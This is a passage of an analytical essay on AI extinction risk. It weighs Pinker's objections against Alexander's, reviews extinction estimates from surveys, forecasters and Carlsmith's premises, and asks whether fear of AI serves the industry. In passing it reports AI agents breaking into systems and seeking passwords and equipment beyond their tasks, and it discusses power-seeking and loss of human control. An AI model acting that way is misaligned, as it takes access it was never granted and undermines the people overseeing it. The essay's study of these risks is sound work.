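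Later work is less favourable to him. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between mental abilities in animals and found an average of only 0.185. If every test depended equally on a general factor, that factor would account for less than a fifth of the differences in scores. Chimpanzees are still better than mice at most mental tasks, which is clear without a statistical factor.

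Alexander says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each skill. This is true across generations, but each generation has had more computing power and data than the last, so almost everything improves at once, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase between the ages of five and fifteen. A better test is to compare many models on many tasks and count the factors needed to explain their scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did this in 2023 with 29 language models and 27 tasks, and needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

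So the evidence that intelligence is a single quantity is mixed. Even in humans, *g* only ranks people against one another. It has no zero, so nobody can say what twice as much of it would be, and it can't be extended upwards indefinitely. Pinker is right about that. But Alexander's forecast doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, because a model that improves at nearly everything will eventually pass people at nearly everything, whether the improvement comes from one ability or many. Uneven abilities would still matter for safety, since an AI that was brilliant at hacking but poor at judging consequences might be more dangerous than one that was equally good at both.

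### Would intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans often want power because natural selection is competitive and our ancestors fought over food, mates and rank, whereas an AI has no such ancestors. In 2022 he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

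In a reply included in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader said that Pinker seemed not to know about instrumental convergence and might not have read about the orthogonality thesis. But Pinker already accepts something very close to that thesis. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, a superintelligence needn't want power, but it needn't care about people either. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion to Pinker's.

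Pinker's argument therefore defeats the idea that an AI would seek power because clever beings do. That idea is common in films, but the leading doomers argue instead that an AI would seek power because power is useful for whatever goal it has. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a small example. Their goal was to pass a test, and they had no ancestors who fought over rank, yet many of them went after passwords and equipment that might be useful.

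The same case also offers Pinker some support. Investigators didn't find agents whose goal was lasting power over anyone, and a task that ends gives an AI no reason to rule the world. The danger depends on whether companies will build AIs whose goals have no natural end, and Pinker's point about evolution doesn't settle that. If the most persistent agents sell best, competition between AI companies might even shape AIs' goals as natural selection shaped ours.

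### The paperclip machine

In his letter, Pinker calls most doomer scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns people's bodies into paperclips. *Enlightenment Now* argues that such stories are absurd because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine must also be able to rearrange matter but unable to understand what somebody meant by an instruction. Pinker thinks that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. In a reply to a critic, published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he added that nobody would build a machine with only one goal.

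This objection to the idea of AI as a literal-minded genie has held up well. Language models are good at working out what people mean. If someone asks Claude for as many paperclips as possible, it will ask about their budget. Companies also train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless all at once.

But the objection conflates understanding a wish with acting on it, although Pinker himself separates the two when he discusses motive. According to Robbins, Alexander holds that machines can acquire goals their builders never intended, because they generalise wrongly or find short cuts to a reward. The incidents of summer 2026 fit that description better than they fit a misunderstanding, since many of the agents knew they were going beyond their task and carried on.

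Events have also weakened the claim about foolish engineers. The engineers did test their systems, and ordinary mistakes in setting up those tests helped cause that summer's break-ins. Those mistakes were far less serious than handing over control of the world, but they show that engineers who can build a powerful system may not be able to contain it.

### Machines that need people

Pinker is also reassured that AI runs on chips people make and electricity people generate. According to Robbins, Alexander replies that people will hand over that control themselves.

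Pinker is right at present, as the RAND study also suggests. But people are protected only as long as they run the power stations and factories. The owners have a commercial reason to automate both, so Alexander's answer doesn't depend on the AI seizing anything.

An AI's dependence on people also gives them less control over it than it seems to. Farmers could in theory starve any government into surrender, but they would all have to stop selling food at the same time, and most of them need the income. The people who supply an AI with chips and electricity would likewise have to agree that it was dangerous and act together while their customers were asking for more of it. That is easiest if the danger is obvious and sudden, but they may never do it if the change is gradual and each new contract looks sensible.

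### Long arguments and the far future

Pinker's complaint about method is broader. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that discussions of AI as an existential threat have lost touch with evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". He blames a habit of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one doubtful step after another. He sees the same habit in parts of two overlapping movements, rationalism, which tries to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks effective altruists went wrong when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with supercomputers that run trillions of uploaded minds. He still supports both movements in their "original, lower-case versions".

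The complaint about the far future is a good one. Suppose a $5,000 donation to a malaria charity saves one life. Suppose also that spending the same sum on preventing extinction lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and that a surviving humanity would have 10^15 descendants. The second donation then saves 1,000 lives on average. But if it lowers the risk by only one in 10^15, it saves one life on average. No experiment could tell those two risk reductions apart, so the comparison depends entirely on a number that somebody made up.

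Concern about AI need not depend on calculations like this. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a policy that lowered the chance of their all dying by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, without counting descendants. Even someone who cared only about their own children would have reason to want the risk lowered.

The complaint about long chains applies better to complete scenarios than to Alexander's reply on intelligence, which has hardly any steps and extrapolates a trend. Extrapolating may be a mistake, but it is a different one, and Pinker has often relied on trends in his own reasoning about progress. *Enlightenment Now* includes many graphs of falling poverty and violence, and treats them as grounds for cautious hope, though not as a guarantee.

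They also disagree about whether machines can suffer. Robbins reports that Alexander cites a "pain vector", a pattern of activity inside a model that goes with pain, and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". The babies had nervous systems like the surgeons' own, and they screamed. A model that learned from human writing would need some internal pattern for pain to write about it, whether or not it felt any, so the vector is weak evidence of suffering. It is still a reason to investigate, and "depraved" is much too strong a word for that concern. None of this affects the risk of extinction, since a machine that feels nothing can be just as dangerous.

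### The line between AI safety and AI doom

Pinker thinks that work on AI safety is sensible but that predictions of doom may do harm. In *Enlightenment Now* he worried about the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom", and he compared fear of AI to fear of the Y2K bug, a computer date fault that people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* objects that he gives no way to weigh the harm of fear against the harm of a real catastrophe. The Y2K comparison is also awkward for him, because one reason so little happened is that programmers had spent years fixing the fault.

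Other critics make a similar distinction. Marcus says that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the real risks worse. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that broke into a website of Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. He concludes that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

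The distinction between safety and doom is useful for deciding what to do first. A developer can keep a test system off the internet without having an opinion about the end of the world. But it is hard to say which category a given failure belongs in. The agent in the Medicare case was a security problem, and it was also an AI doing something its makers didn't want, which is what doomers have been warning about. If the same fault in a much more capable system could kill millions of people, safety and doom are different degrees of one problem. Pinker needs a reason to think the faults will stay small, and his arguments about mechanisms and motives don't provide one.

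*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued that Pinker's views and those of safety researchers should not be so far apart, and that a small number of people working on alignment probably couldn't do much harm. The second point was fair when few people had heard of the subject, but it is weaker now that legislators discuss extinction, because a mistaken fear could lead to bad laws.

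The two men are closest on policy. Robbins finds that both want regulation and neither wants a ban now. Alexander thinks, though, that if alignment research fails, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents, because a company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but it works badly for very large ones. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk by spending $20 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the precaution is worth the money. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it does better financially by taking the risk. Insurance doesn't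 solve this unless the law requires enough of it, and no insurer could cover a loss of that size. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Someone who expects even the worst accidents to be moderate can reasonably leave much of the work to the courts, while someone who takes the larger ones seriously needs rules that apply before an accident happens.

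## How likely extinction is thought to be, and whether the fear serves the industry

How strict AI rules should be depends partly on how likely the worst accidents are. In September 2026 millions of people learned that some researchers building AI put the chance of human extinction above one in ten.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. Coxon said that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move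 faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini thinks it spread because the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and because Hubinger agreed so quickly. She criticizes Coxon for naming no dangerous project, publishing no emails and proposing no law. This is fair, since the post is evidence of what his colleagues believe, not of whether they are right. Critics also disputed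 his standing because he reportedly spent only weeks or a few months at Anthropic, but Marcus points out that he had already worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years.

### What the personal estimates mean

Other insiders gave higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

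These people are often answering different questions. Axios reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which needn't mean that anyone dies. The list gives Paul Christiano's figure as 46%, which in the original 2023 post was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%.

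The deadline attached to an estimate matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, a 70% chance within three years works out to about 33% a year, a 10% chance within a decade to about 1% a year, and a 10% chance by 2100 to about 0.14% a year. The last two appear in headlines as "a 10% chance of doom".

None of these numbers comes from a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". Inside an AI company, someone who says 10% may simply mean that nobody knows.

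### Surveys of researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

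Another 661 respondents got the same question, but with people's inability to control AI named as the cause. Their median was higher, at 10%. One cause can't be more likely than all causes combined, so at least some of these answers were not careful estimates. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the survey's links with effective altruism, which has increasingly focused on AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader defends the method and says the results of a 2024 round are "coming soon".

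Another survey suggests that extinction is rarely AI researchers' main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3% named an existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI, while 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

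The two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks widespread misinformation is almost certain may well worry more about the misinformation. The later survey measures what researchers care about most, not how likely they think extinction is. O'Donovan and colleagues would not consider this a flaw, because they think a single probability hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement.

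It is also unclear how much expertise in building AI helps people judge the risk of extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

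### Forecasting panels

Forecasters have more practice with probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, with a catastrophe defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause one. Their median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%.

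Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the institute's newest round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and gives separate results for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the median expert sees a 10% chance. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than 10% of people, about 820 million today, so the same experts' estimates for extinction should be lower.

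| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
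| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and was asked a slightly differently worded question, so its answers are weak evidence of what people in general think.

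Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within a year or so, and in 2022 they badly underestimated AI progress. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. This weakens any extinction estimate that depended on AI improving slowly, though it doesn't show that their estimates were too low. In the 2026 results, the experts' figure is five times as high when progress is rapid.

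The experts considered dictatorship more likely than an AI catastrophe. They estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. They estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by combining the probabilities of six premises, each given the earlier ones. The wording in the table below follows the summary in *AI Probability Trees*, and the last column shows how often the chain of premises would break at each step.

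| Premise | Probability | Chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands the world and outdoes the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% | 35% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 13% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that only seem aligned | 40% | 31% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
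| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The risk is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Most of Carlsmith's optimism came from the chance that such AI would not be possible by 2070, or would not be especially hard to make safe. He expected people to stop a disaster already under way in only 8% of cases.

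AI has since improved so much that 65% looks low for the first premise. But even if the first two premises were certain, the total would rise only to 9.9%. Anyone who uses Carlsmith's premises and gets a much higher figure must be more pessimistic about alignment, or about people's ability to correct mistakes. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he no longer fully endorses the individual numbers.

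Nate Soares used three broader premises and got 77%. Most of the hope came from the chance that AI would arrive later than he expected. He and Yudkowsky think long chains of premises like Carlsmith's tend to make the estimate too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving any step a probability near 100%, so almost any conclusion looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

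The multiplication was correct, but the stages were not independent. A candidate who has survived five of them is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, people would probably be worse at controlling it than they seem today.

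The estimate can also depend on whether one divides catastrophe or survival into steps. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only 33%. Someone who gets a 5% risk from one list and a 67% risk from the other has made a mistake somewhere, and comparing the lists may help find it. Carlsmith's method is useful even if his total is wrong, because it shows which step two people disagree about.

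### Do the companies believe it?

When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so many people suspected the post was an advertisement. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation.

The evidence suggests that the fear is sincere, even if it serves the industry. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand.

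The fear also predates the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a private email to Elon Musk that May, he said it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic.

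Resignations are better evidence of what the people who leave believe than of what the executives who stay believe, and people can benefit from a belief they sincerely hold. But Marcus, who thinks the predictions are wrong, accepts that at least some of the companies really believe them.

### Does the fear make them richer?

Marcus charges that a decade of doomer talk has made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful. He says investors "toss in billions more" whenever doomers warn that AI will kill everyone. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry was allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says it promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe the myth itself.

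The charge fits how the companies began, because people who wanted to prevent a disaster helped to create the race they now warn about. DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

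The claim about money since then is weaker. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the explanation is plausible. Companies whose leaders dismiss the danger have also attracted money easily. Nvidia, for example, became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, one of the best-known opponents of doomers.

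Lobbying is another way to test the charge. If companies spread fear to get rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, they should welcome strict regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, which could have suited an established company. But the next month Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic concluded that the bill, once amended, would probably do more good than harm. The governor vetoed it.

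American lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024 and Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, spent about $24 million. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the gap proves little. Taken together, though, these records don't suggest a campaign for strict rules. OpenAI seems to have supported regulation in general more than the specific laws proposed.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

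Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake nude images and pollution from data centres. This objection does not depend on the companies being insincere or gaining from the fear.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present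 harms than about catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce this, and its small difference was in the opposite direction. Reading five headlines once is also quite unlike reading weeks of alarming news, and the experiments took place in 2024, long before Coxon's post.

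*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't rule out that governments and funders could be distracted even if the public isn't. Bareis and colleagues report that talk of extinction has reached the highest levels of politics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about it to the European Parliament in 2023. But the AI Act that the EU adopted the next year deals largely with present uses of AI, such as hiring and facial recognition. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, who vetoed SB 1047, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

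Lawmakers have continued to pass laws on AI's present harms, but nobody knows how many more they would have passed without the talk of extinction. Some competition for researchers' time is unavoidable, because a researcher who spends the year on superintelligence can't spend it checking hiring software for bias. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs exist but find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

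Warnings about extinction may not be a good way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A company that used talk of extinction to distract the public from job losses might frighten people, but it would be using the theme least likely to make them act.

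### What insiders' beliefs are worth

Even if a company did profit from fear of AI, the fear could still be justified, just as fires are a real danger even though smoke alarm sellers have a reason to talk about them. People who dismiss the danger may also have a financial motive, since an investor in AI may lose money if governments restrict it. Such a motive is a reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

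An insider's motives affect how much their warning should count as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious. If an insider is three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is serious as when it isn't, a warning should raise your estimate to about 14%. If the insider would have given the same warning either way, to please colleagues or raise the share price, your estimate should stay at 5%. And if ten insiders learned the same arguments from the same books, their warnings don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

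Selection also skews expert opinion. People who fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, while people who think it harmless and useful are more likely to spend their careers building it. O'Donovan and colleagues add that those closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and recommend being sceptical of anyone with a political or financial stake.

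Marcus thinks insiders are good witnesses to what their companies believe, but he doubts they know much about how the rest of the world works. That is a sensible way to read Hubinger's post. His 10% estimate depends partly on what governments do and on whether an AI could physically reach everyone, and he has no special knowledge of either. But his job requires him to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he had little to gain by admitting that it doesn't.
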